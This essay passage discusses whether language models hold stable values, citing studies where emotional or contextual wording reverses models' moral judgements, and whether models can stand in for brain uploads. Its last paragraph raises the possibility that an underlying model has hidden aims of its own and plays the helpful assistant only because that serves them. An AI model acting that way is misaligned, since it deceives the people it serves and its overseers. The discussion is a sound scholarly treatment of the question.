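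These failures don't disprove the claim that a program can have human values, which the argument from uploads supports. But they are a good reason not to infer how a model will behave from how well it talks about ethics.

### Why a model is a poor stand-in for an upload

Researchers can compare one version of a language model with another, but they can't compare it with an original, because it isn't a copy of anyone. Their experiments are therefore some evidence of how a digital mind might change after it is created, but almost none of whether scanning a brain would preserve a conscience.

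It is also unclear how much character a model has to preserve. *Do LLMs Have Values?* defines a model's values as a stable structure of preferences behind its judgements in many contexts, but other studies suggest that these judgements are not very stable. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional wording to moral questions and found that it could reverse up to 20 per cent of the models' judgements. Human judges did not shift in the same systematic way. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a dilemma over whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. When the researchers mentioned sleepless nights and anxiety, some models switched completely from one choice to the other.

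If a woman changed her mind because a question was worded slightly differently, we would hesitate to say that she had a settled view for her upload to keep. A tester who asked a model the question once before a change and once after, in slightly different words, might blame the change for a difference that the wording caused.

Even perfectly stable answers to a questionnaire about values would not establish what motivates a model. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the assistant's aims are the only ones in the system. On one view, the underlying model is like a computer running a simulation and has no aims of its own. On another, it has its own aims and plays the assistant only because that serves them. The questionnaire would then record the assistant's values rather than the underlying model's.
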